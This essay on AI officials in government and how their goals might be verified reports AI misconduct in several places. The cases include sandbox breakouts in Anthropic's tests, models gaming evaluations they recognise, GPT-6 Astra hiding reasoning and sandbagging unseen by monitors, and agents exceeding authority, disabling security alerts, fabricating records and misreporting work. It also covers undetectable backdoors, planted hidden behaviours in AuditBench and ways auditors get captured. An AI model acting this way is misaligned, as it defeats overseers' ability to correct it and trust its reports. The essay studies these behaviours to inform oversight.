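In the same model, halving the gap in aims cuts the loss that a check prevents to a quarter. Suppose a review would prevent three-quarters of the loss but add 1 unit of its own. If the official wants 2 million extra doses, the loss is 4 units and the review prevents 3, so it is worth having. If she wants 1 million extra, the loss is 1 unit and the review prevents only 0.75, so it is no longer worth having.

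Uncertainty about the official's aims also causes losses. Suppose there is a 50% chance that she wants the same number of doses as the legislature, a 25% chance that she wants 2 million too many and a 25% chance that she wants 2 million too few. She is right on average, but the expected loss is 2, and the review is worth having because it prevents 1.5 of that. If an audit showed that she wanted the same number as the legislature, the expected loss would fall to zero, and the legislature could drop the review without changing the official. This is the best argument that verification is valuable in itself, since the legislature might have had a good official all along and kept the checks only because it couldn't be sure.

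A principal can also give an agent partial discretion. Laussel and Long (2019) studied a politician whose preferred policy voters do not know. They found that a constitution should set a floor and a cap on policy and let him choose anything in between. The range should be wider when there is more uncertainty about the conditions he will face. A government could set similar limits for an AI official, for example by letting it award contracts up to a certain value without approval and raising that limit as the evidence about its goals improved.

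The ally principle has exceptions. *Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz, 2004) found that surprisingly few results depend on the principal's being averse to risk, which suggests that the squared loss in the vaccine example is mostly a convenience. The agent's ability to carry out the policy she chooses matters more, since the ally principle holds in the standard models when agents face no uncertainty in doing so. An official who wants exactly what the legislature wants, but typically misjudges demand by 2 million doses, causes an expected loss of 4. The expert who wants 1 million too many causes a loss of only 1, so the legislature should prefer her to its closest ally.

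*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) describes a stranger exception to the ally principle. If an agent can face only a limited number of situations, and his aims differ moderately from the principal's, the ally principle can fail for small changes in the gap between their aims. The principal may even prefer an amateur to an expert. As the number of possible situations grows, the best arrangement approaches the standard model's, so this exception probably matters little for officials who deal with varied cases. Competence is a much more serious problem, because the ally principle justifies fewer checks on an official whose goals are known and whose judgement is sound, and an audit of goals establishes only the first.

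### How procedure took the place of judgement

The law professor Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, makes the most detailed argument that better knowledge of AI officials could allow lighter controls on government. He begins with a dilemma he calls the "capability-accountability trap". Governments need experts to deal with complicated technology, but judges, legislators and the public cannot easily understand the experts' work, and so cannot tell whether it is done properly.

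He dates the American version of this problem to 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railways. Judges could not tell whether a freight rate was reasonable. By 1913 the Supreme Court had settled on reviewing the record of the commission's proceedings to see whether the commission had enough evidence and had treated the parties fairly. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 extended this approach to most federal agencies. From the 1970s courts also asked whether an agency had considered all relevant factors and given adequate reasons. Judges could check that an agency had given reasons but often could not tell whether those reasons were good. Justice John Paul Stevens reportedly admitted during deliberations on a 1984 pollution case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

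Caputo calls these requirements procedural proxies, meaning required procedures, such as a written record or a hearing, that stand in for direct knowledge of an official's motives and reasoning. He thinks each one was a sensible response to the problem of its time, but lawmakers and courts kept adding new ones without removing the old.

His example is the American air-quality standard for PM2.5, the particles less than 2.5 micrometres across found in smoke and exhaust. The Environmental Protection Agency recently took three years to change one number in it. The agency had to process 700,000 comments, which would take one person nearly twelve working years to read at two minutes each. It also published a 200-page preamble, although the law asks for a "concise general statement". Caputo also argues that these procedures favour people who can afford to use them. A construction company that may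 sue over a pollution rule gets the agency's attention, while the asthmatic children who will breathe the air do not. Agencies then write for the judge who may hear the lawsuit, which makes their reasons even harder for the public to follow.

### What could replace the proxies

AI might change this because people could influence and inspect an AI official in ways that don't work on a human one. A manager can monitor her staff, pay them for good work and encourage loyalty, but this is expensive and they still have personal goals. A developer can adjust the AI system itself, for instance by training it on people's ratings of its answers or on written principles. Training changes an official's objectives more directly than pay or discipline does, though it doesn't always produce the ones the developer wanted.

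Interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model, might also reveal how an AI official reached its decision. American law requires agencies to give the true reasons for their actions, not justifications invented later, but judges cannot observe an official's thoughts to check the stated reasons. Caputo (2025) suggested in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that interpretability and monitoring of a model's written reasoning could guarantee legitimacy more fully than is possible with human agencies. If auditors could see that a benefits system had refused a claim because of the medical evidence, and not because the claimant was unlikely to appeal, there would be less for a hearing to uncover.

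Caputo's largest claim is that if technical methods could reliably show that a system had "pursued authorized objectives and relied only on legally-relevant considerations", the law could depend less on procedural proxies and return to something like direct review of decisions. He calls this possibility speculative, and current audits and interpretability methods do not provide such evidence. But he proposes three reforms that he thinks agencies could begin with existing technology.

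Under the first, an agency would compile a "Model and System Dossier" for any AI system it relies on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would describe what the system is for, whether a human reviews its outputs, what data its developers trained it on, how accurate it is for different groups, how it performed under deliberate attack, and how the agency watches for faults. It would also log every change and name the people responsible. The dossier would become part of the record that a court examines, so a claimant could use its gaps to challenge a decision. A system that sorts mail would need a much less detailed dossier than one that recommends refusing disability benefits.

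The second reform would require the agency to update the dossier, give notice and explain the likely effects when a change to the model materially affects outcomes, the reasoning behind them, the groups concerned or the system's basic design. Caputo imagines a disability system that relied mainly on work history but relies on medical evidence after retraining. It might approve the same share of claims as before, but claimants would need to prepare their cases differently. If an update in effect changes the rule the system applies, the agency would have to follow the normal process for amending a rule.

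Third, courts would defer to audits rather than expertise. If an agency had compiled its dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent confirmation that it met the required standard, judges would presume the technical side of its decision was reasonable. A claimant could still win by proving a specific flaw, such as a bias the audit missed, but a general complaint that AI is untrustworthy would not be enough.

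None of these reforms removes a procedure by itself, and the dossier adds one. Caputo expects savings because an agency can use one audit to support many decisions. In an invented example, an audit that cost $20 million and saved $50 of procedure on each claim would pay for itself after 400,000 claims. The Social Security Administration decides millions of disability claims a year, so it could recover that cost. But if it updated the model every three months and needed a full new audit each time, it would have to process 1.6 million claims a year to break even. Caputo's case therefore depends on audit costs growing more slowly than the complexity of the systems and the work they do. If auditing a model twice as complex always cost twice as much, agencies would remain in the same trap, with the burden coming from auditors' reports instead of preambles.

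Caputo's own account of agency work suggests that the argument is strongest for benefit claims. Most of these involve applying fairly definite rules to the facts of one person's life, and he thinks AI can help most with them. Setting an air-quality standard involves uncertain science and a choice about how much cost people should bear for cleaner air. Caputo says that such choices require democratic legitimation, which no technical system can supply, however capable. In the 2025 paper, he also defends public participation because the people a rule affects may know things the agency does not. Verified goals would therefore have saved only part of the three years spent on the PM2.5 standard. AI could have sorted the 700,000 comments much faster, but that would have depended more on the system's capability than on whether the agency had verified its goals.

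Anthropic links trust to verification in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the character and conduct it wants its Claude models to have. The company asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight during the present period of AI development, on the grounds that people cannot yet understand and verify an AI's motives and reasoning well enough to rely on its judgement instead. It expects to allow more autonomy as trust grows. This is a developer's policy for its own product and not evidence that the policy works. Like Caputo's argument, though, it makes an AI's freedom depend on what people can confirm about it, so good values that nobody can confirm are not enough.

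### Does distrust spoil a machine?

Checks can also make human officials behave worse, which was part of the objection to Hume's maxim that Vermeule reports. The economist Bruno Frey argued in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997) that rules that treat everyone as a potential cheat can weaken the public spirit that made many people behave well without them. If that is right, a government that distrusts good officials can lose some of their public spirit as well as the time they spend complying with checks.

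Mansbridge makes a similar point using an experiment by the psychologist Edward Deci. Subjects solved puzzles in three sessions, and one group was paid for each completed puzzle in the second session only. When the experimenter left the room during the third, the people who had been paid did fewer puzzles than those who had not. The payment seemed to have replaced their interest in the puzzles themselves. Solving puzzles in an experiment is very different from government work, but Mansbridge thinks that close control of civil servants similarly weakens the motivation of those who already want to do good work.

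This drawback probably doesn't arise in the same way with AI officials, because their goals don't change when an inspector reads their records. Frey's finding is one of the best reasons to trust good human officials, but it is a much weaker reason to relax checks on AI officials.

A related problem could still arise if developers trained the system on inspection results. Suppose a benefits agency retrained its system to reduce the number of refusals that tribunals overturn. The system could do this by deciding claims correctly, or by refusing people who were unlikely to appeal. In the second case, the check would cause the misconduct it was supposed to detect. This risk is a reason to keep some inspections out of training, but it doesn't justify abandoning inspections.

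### From lighter procedure to joined powers

Caputo argues for lighter administrative procedure, which might shorten hearings, but he does not propose to merge the branches. His plan depends on their separation. Congress would make the final decision on what an audit must contain, courts would decide whether an agency had met the standard, and the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would help audit executive agencies.

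His reasoning can extend to the separation of roles within an agency. American courts have often let one agency investigate, prosecute and judge the same case, but in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Supreme Court gave people facing civil penalties from the Securities and Exchange Commission a right to a jury trial. One good reason for keeping prosecutors and judges apart is that officials who have built a case want to win it. If auditors could show that an AI official had no such wish, that reason would be weaker. But someone who has spent months gathering evidence for one side may overlook evidence for the other even without wanting to win, and knowing an official's goals doesn't rule that out. The agency could give the decision to a fresh copy of the system that had not built the case, though it would share the first copy's blind spots.

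Verification might even support dividing power further. Congress long protected the heads of some expert agencies from dismissal by the president, until the Supreme Court ended most of that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. On Caputo's reading, outsiders could not tell whether independent experts were serving the public, so the Court gave responsibility to a president whom voters could at least identify and blame. If outsiders could verify what an agency was trying to do, the case for letting it work independently of the president would be stronger. A verified AI official might then need fewer checks on its individual decisions but have more protection from the rest of the executive.

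The argument has much less force against the separation of the legislature, the executive and the courts. A hearing may substitute for knowing why an official acted, but an elected legislature decides what officials ought to want, and evidence about an AI official's goals cannot settle that question. The selection model also requires a principal who is free to choose and replace the agent. If the same AI official wrote the benefits statute, applied it and heard the appeals, nobody outside it would be left to decide whether it still had the right goals. Good evidence about those goals could therefore justify shorter hearings, fewer routine inspections and perhaps a single system that investigates and decides simple claims, long before it could justify letting that system write the law.

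## How well can an AI system's goals be verified now?

Caputo's proposals need auditors who can tell what goals an AI system has. Auditors can watch what the system does in tests, read the reasoning it writes before answering, or examine its internal calculations. An alignment audit, meaning a structured investigation of whether a model has goals that its developer did not intend or did not disclose, can combine all three. With each method, auditors have to infer the goal from indirect evidence, and each inference depends on an assumption that may be false.

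### Watching what the system does

A behavioural test puts a system in an invented situation and records what it does. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) describes Anthropic's Siren test, which gives a model a routine task inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment it is not allowed to leave. The testers weaken the sandbox and put something useful just outside it, such as a file of passwords. A model that breaks out only reaches a second sandbox, so it can do no real damage. Across more than 1,700 scenarios, recent Claude models looked or reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, between 21% and 32% of the time, though they rarely misused what they found. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less.

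The fall suggests that most of these models were not set on escaping, because a system with that aim would have little reason to stop when someone stated the rule. They may have misjudged what the task allowed. But stating the rule might also have made the scenario look more like a test, and a model that behaves well only in tests would then have stopped too. A tester who infers a goal from the result has to assume the system would act the same way in office.

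Newer models do much better on tests of this kind. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives Anthropic's results for more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Anthropic had given its newer models extra training against rule-breaking, and one of Siren's developers thinks this could be a main reason for the improvement. The training may have made the models respect limits more in general, but it may also have taught them to recognize this kind of test.

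### When the system recognises the test

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), twelve models read transcripts of AI systems at work and estimated the probability that each transcript came from a test. The leading commercial models did much better than chance. Four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For some well-known benchmarks, three of the newest commercial models gave an average probability above 83% that the transcripts came from a test.

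A model can spoil a test by recognising it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out which web-research test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Recognition can also spoil a test of conduct. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained models not to scheme, which means covertly pursuing aims their developers did not intend. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that the training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from models that noticed the test.

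In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes a small experiment that shows how large this effect might be. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, was given a task with a tempting shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, and in 7% when peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but this pattern would worry a government most, because the newer model cheats less often while its good conduct depends more on being told about the test.

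Other evidence suggests the opposite. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study that the researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published in November. They compared six models' results on a safety test, which measures whether a model respects warnings, with the models' behaviour in similar situations in anonymised records of real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

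The models' written reasoning suggested an explanation. It contained references to being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test attempts, against 5% to 24% in real use. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they treated the warning as one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only roughly, and six models are a small sample.

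Evaluation awareness makes a test score less informative, but it doesn't always inflate the score. A benefits system that mistook an audit for a fraud exercise might reject valid claims during the audit but pay them once in office. OpenAI expects the problem to grow, since each generation of its models detects tests more easily, and a setting that looked realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. Even simulations built from real conversations can contain small inconsistencies that reveal the test.

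The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for relying less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. It notes that in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural suite, Mythos Preview, an earlier Claude model, privately considered that it might be in a test, and that it did so more often in the scenarios that mattered most, such as those about resisting shutdown. Live monitoring would avoid much of this problem, but the evidence would arrive only after the government had given the system some power, so the government would have to remain able to take that power back.

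### Reading the system's written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can reveal things that the decision alone would not. For example, an auditor might find that just before a benefits system refused a claimant, it wrote that she had no lawyer and was unlikely to appeal. But reading the chain of thought is only useful if it includes the considerations that determined the answer and if the model does not tailor it to its readers.

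OpenAI's own evidence suggests that both assumptions have become less safe. On 3 September 2026 the company released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, and published its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI found that Astra could control its chain of thought better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast reports that the measure of control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the problem may be limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

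According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI built Astra with looped Transformers, which pass calculations through the same layers several times, so the model can do more work before it writes anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent it sets. If other companies adopt the technique and extend it, people might eventually be unable to follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

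These tests show what Astra can do under instruction, not what it tends to do. OpenAI also reports that Astra respects security limits better than Sol did. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Better conduct probably explains much of the fall. But a monitor that relied partly on written reasoning would also raise fewer flags about a model whose reasoning revealed less, so the fall is hard to interpret separately from the test results.

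An auditor therefore learns less from finding nothing suspicious in Astra's reasoning than from finding nothing suspicious in Sol's, even if Astra is the better-behaved model. OpenAI accepts much of this and says the results underline the need for ways to audit alignment that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers examine activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They try to translate patterns in those numbers into concepts, such as "this is a medical record" or "this is a test". To infer a goal, they must assume that the translation is right and that the concept influenced what the model did. They also have to examine the relevant patterns, which is hard if nobody suspects what is wrong with the model.

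Anthropic now uses interpretability tools to study evaluation awareness, including awareness that a model does not put in writing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method the company used for Mythos 5.2. An investigator uses the tools to review each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings of the model's internals link its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

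This is progress on the problem Santos-Grueiro identified, that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a system that is always good from one that is good only in tests. Internal readings could in principle tell them apart. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness of being tested changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen's study shows why the direction matters. If awareness made the model behave worse as often as better, the 43% figure would be a sign of noisy tests. If it nearly always made the model behave better, the audit would have overstated how well the model behaves in real use.

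The scores also depend on the judge. If the judge is an AI model, it may share some faults with the model under review, so the two may agree and both be wrong. To reduce this risk, an auditor could test the reading directly by changing the internal signal and checking whether behaviour changes with it.

### How often audits find a planted fault

To learn how often an audit succeeds, researchers need models whose faults they already know. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*. They trained an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of fourteen hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or keeping a secret geopolitical loyalty. They made four versions for each behaviour, combining two ways of instilling it with two ways of training the model not to admit it.

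They then had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigate. It questioned each model at length, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The investigator did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool set.

With only an ordinary chat user's access, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tools let a helper model write many varied prompts for the auditor. In one, text completion, the model under audit continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In another, prefilling, the auditor supplies the opening words of the model's answer. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. All three may bring out something the model has learned not to reveal when responding as an assistant.

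| Tools added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the hidden behaviour |
|---|---|
| Adjusting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |

The best result is much better than guessing but well below the 90% catch rate in the earlier example. It also combines very different results for different models. Text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it. The three tools gave much smaller gains on models that had learned from demonstrations, and those gains largely disappeared when the models also had the stronger training against confession. An AI official with a bad goal would probably have acquired it in neither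 way, so nobody knows which figure would apply to it.

Interpretability tools helped less than expected. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from demonstrations and had the same weaker training, they made almost no difference. Some tools produced good evidence, but the investigator rarely called on them, could not separate the signal from the noise, or never turned the evidence into a correct guess. The small gains may therefore partly reflect the investigator's limits, and a stronger model or a team of people might do better with the same evidence.

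The investigator succeeded less often overall with Petri than with plain chat, but each approach was better at revealing different behaviours. The investigator identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's summaries and in only 17 without them. It identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 37 runs with the summaries and 60 without. A government using two audits would want them to miss different problems, as these do.

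All 56 models in *AuditBench* had a hidden behaviour, so the main experiment measures how often an audit catches a bad model but not how often it would wrongly flag a sound one. An investigator that always makes ten guesses will report a fault even in a sound model. A government appointing AI officials would need both rates, and would need them for models with faults that nobody introduced deliberately.

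OpenAI has some evidence about faults of that kind. According to Infobae, the company gives AI systems called auditing agents a large amount of computing power to search for failures in other models. They found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that were slowing them down, and fabricated records without telling the user. In a case OpenAI had disclosed earlier, an agent switched off security alerts because it took a user's order not to send messages on Slack, an office messaging service, to cover monitoring notifications as well. The agent had apparently misread the instruction, but an auditor who saw only the missing alerts could easily have concluded that it was trying to avoid oversight.

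### A model that failed

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back for instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and how it reported its work to the user.

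This is a good example of verification working. The tests found faults that would matter greatly in an official, and the developer accepted a costly delay because of them.

A failure is also easier to interpret than a pass, because a model that misreports its actions in a test has shown that it can do so, while one that reports them honestly may have noticed the test. Hsu and Arnesen's results show that some failures are artefacts too. But if OpenAI was wrong to shelve the model, the company lost time and money, whereas if it had wrongly released the model, much of the harm would have fallen on other people.

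According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will look for the root cause of the deceptive behaviour and use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, to encourage the correct behaviour. It plans to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. The repair is sensible but carries the same risk as retraining a benefits system on tribunal results, so OpenAI would need new tests to tell whether the fault was gone.

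In a report on misalignment that Engadget quotes, OpenAI said it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer.

### What Anthropic claims about its newest models

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports that the company says high-stakes risks from misalignment remain low, and that the model did as well as recent versions or better on most measures of alignment. According to Help Net Security, the evidence behind the assessment came from monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from inside the company, external testing and interpretability research. Anthropic also says that the two models more often voiced suspicion of being tested than any other recent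 Claude model did, which makes their real-world conduct harder to predict.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which reports on the models' abilities and safety tests, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from the company's earlier estimate of "very low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic deserves credit for revising its assessment publicly, but it did so after something had gone wrong. A government that chose an AI official based on the earlier assessment would have been relying on a level of confidence that the developer later gave up.

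Outside confirmation of an AI system's goals is more limited than it first appears. The model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 was tested before release by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body; METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do; and Frontier Design. Testing a model does not imply agreement with its developer's conclusion about its goals. Anthropic cites METR's work in the summary of its September card for Mythos 5.1 to support its finding on AI research ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 also uses external testing in its summary to support the finding on research ability, but refers readers to Anthropic's own August risk report for the finding on alignment.

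In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, an independent reading of Anthropic's newest system card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low but disputes the company's conclusion about AI research. He is a careful and often critical reader, but he relied on the company's published evidence and did not audit the model himself.

Even if the assessment is right, it concerns catastrophic or high-stakes harm, which is not what a benefits agency would be asking about. A system could pose very little risk of catastrophe and still refuse claims from people who seemed unlikely to appeal. "Low" is also a category, not a probability, so nobody can put it into the formula for residual doubt. Anthropic gave a more general warning in November, which Ryan quotes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*: "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". In the company's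 example, a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test that counted refusals, even though it had failed people in a crisis. To verify a benefits system, an agency would have to build tests for the goals it cares about, and could not simply use the developer's.

### Limits that better tools would not remove

Some limits on verification would remain even with better tools. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022, on assumptions common in cryptography, that someone who trains a model can plant certain behaviour that no efficient test (roughly, one that finishes in a practical amount of time) will find. The proof concerns behaviour hidden on purpose. It does not show that all hidden behaviour is undetectable, and it gives no reason to think that accidental faults are equally hard to find. But it does mean that a government cannot rely only on inspecting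 the finished model and also needs to know who trained it and what they did.

Formal verification, or mathematical proof that a program meets a specification, is the strongest evidence anyone could have, but it covers only properties that people can state exactly. Engineers might prove that the payment software around a procurement system never releases more than $1 million without a second signature. They could not prove that the system seeks good value for the public, because nobody has defined good value precisely enough. Proof is therefore better suited to verifying limits on what an AI official can do than to verifying its goals.

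### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

No government has perfect knowledge of people, so it would be unfair to hold these methods to that standard. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the polygraph, the best-known attempt to check human motives with an instrument. An examiner asks questions while the machine records heart rate and other physical responses, then infers from those responses whether the person is lying. Like an alignment auditor, the examiner measures one thing to infer another. Fear of being disbelieved can produce the same responses as a lie.

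The council considered a hypothetical agency that screens 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumed the test was more accurate than it thought polygraphs could be in practice. The agency can set the test either to catch most of the spies or to flag few loyal employees.

| Result | Suspicious setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
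| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

Neither setting is attractive, mainly because spies are rare. The suspicious one puts almost 1,600 loyal people under investigation to find eight spies, and the lenient one leaves eight of the ten spies in their jobs. The National Research Council explains that the share of guilty people in a group affects the number of false accusations far more than the test's accuracy or setting does. If half of 10,000 criminal suspects were guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed the same test would be guilty. Among the 10,000 employees, at least 95% of those who failed would be innocent. The council says this holds for any test of similar accuracy, whatever it measures.

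The National Research Council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for American agencies to rely on in screening employees. The Energy Department later cut the number of employees covered by its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. The council also warned that too much faith in the test could lead agencies to relax their other security measures. Reducing checks on verified AI officials carries the same danger if people overrate the audit.

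AI systems have several advantages over people as test subjects. A false alarm can damage a loyal employee's career, which is a strong reason to be lenient with people, but a false alarm about a model mainly uses up its developer's time and computing. A government that planned to use one model for 10,000 posts could set a very low threshold for alarm and spend months investigating each one. The council also lamented the lack of a more accurate test to follow up a polygraph. Auditors of AI can follow up a worrying result with internal readings, written reasoning or thousands of variations on the same case. None of these is reliable alone, but nobody can do anything comparable with a human candidate.

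Researchers can also test an audit by planting a fault in a model and checking whether the audit finds it. Field studies of the polygraph often had no known answer to check against, because nobody could be sure who had lied. Laboratory studies did have one, usually from a mock crime, but the council thought their results overstated how well the test would work outside the laboratory. The planted behaviours in *AuditBench* are similar to mock crimes, so its success rates may not carry over to faults that arise by accident.

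The rate of faults probably differs too. The council knew of one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. Recent AI models have misbehaved in tests and incidents far more often, though most of their faults were much less serious than spying. Their rate is closer to that of the criminal suspects than to that of the employees. A model that fails an audit therefore probably does have a fault, as GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have had. A pass leaves more doubt than it would for someone from a group that was nearly all loyal.

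I think an AI system's goals are already easier to check than a person's for faults that appear often enough in ordinary work, such as exceeding its authority or misreporting what it did. This is because auditors can test the same system repeatedly before it takes office.

The evidence is much weaker for a goal that would affect behavior only in rare and important circumstances, such as a disputed election. Governments are also bad at detecting that kind of disloyalty in people, but people's physical responses to a polygraph change little from one decade to the next, while AI models change every few months. One of the main ways of checking a model's reasoning became less reliable in the single generation between Sol and Astra, so an audit method that works on one AI official may need testing again before anyone uses it on a newer one.

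## Who would check the verifiers?

If an audit method can stop working from one model to the next, somebody has to keep deciding whether the method is still adequate and whether the latest system has passed. Suppose a government abolishes most appeals against its benefits system because an audit firm has found that the system aims at correct decisions. Claimants then depend on the firm about as much as they once did on the tribunal. If the firm is careless or corrupt, there may be nobody left to correct its mistakes.

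Madison's argument therefore seems to shift from the officials to their auditors, who are human and so open to the same doubts. Auditors are also more worth corrupting than an ordinary official. A contractor who wanted to cheat a system of 10,000 separately vetted procurement officers would have to bribe many people. If one model fills all 10,000 posts, he needs only a model that favours him and an auditor who will pass it, and the public then learns nothing about the system from that auditor's approval.

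This is not yet a reason to give up on verification. The public may find it easier to watch a few dozen auditors than 10,000 officials. Madison had officials watch one another instead of relying on a perfectly trustworthy person at the top. A government might do the same with auditors, provided the arrangement guards against the ways auditors fail.

### Four routes to capture

A verifier is captured when it, or the standard it applies, is controlled by those it is supposed to check. This can happen in at least four ways, and a defence against one may offer no protection against the others.

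Whoever trains the system can train a hidden loyalty into it before any auditor examines it. An engineer could train a procurement system to favour any bid that contains a certain unusual phrase, then sell the phrase to a supplier. An honest auditor might still find nothing, because Goldwasser and her colleagues proved that a trainer can hide some behaviour from every efficient test. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, an article by legal scholars in Lawfare, asks how Congress and the public could be confident that a system bought for the executive branch has no such "backdoors", and leaves the question open.

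An audited party can influence an audit by paying the auditor or limiting what she sees. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the people who measured their pollution, and many of the measurements were false. An AI developer could instead restrict access, by giving the auditor a week with the model when the work takes three months or by withholding the training records. Caputo warns that companies selling AI to agencies may resist audits that would reveal a system's limits, citing trade secrets, and may make it expensive for an agency to switch suppliers. An agency that can't switch can do little about a bad audit result.

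A government can appoint a friendly auditor or dismiss a hostile one. A Lawfare article cites the recent mass firings of American inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing inside federal agencies, as one reason for concern. A government can also keep an auditor and classify her findings. The same article describes a "double black box", in which national security secrecy hides an AI system that was already hard to understand.

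Somebody can also rewrite the standard. Suppose a ministry defines a correct benefits decision as one that no tribunal overturns. A system that denies benefits to people who are unlikely to appeal would meet that standard, and even an honest, well-paid and independent auditor would have to pass it. Caputo describes a related practice, value laundering, in which officials hide a political choice inside a technical system and blame the machine for the result. He would require agencies to record how they made such choices, including what error rates they chose to tolerate. But he also allows that an executive body such as the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) could decide what an audit must contain. The people who run the AI officials would then also define what counts as a good official. A ruler who openly wanted officials loyal to himself would not need any of these methods.

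### Albania's incorruptible minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella to his cabinet and said it would take charge of public procurement. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports his claim that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. In a recorded video, Diella's avatar told parliament that it had no personal ambitions or interests.

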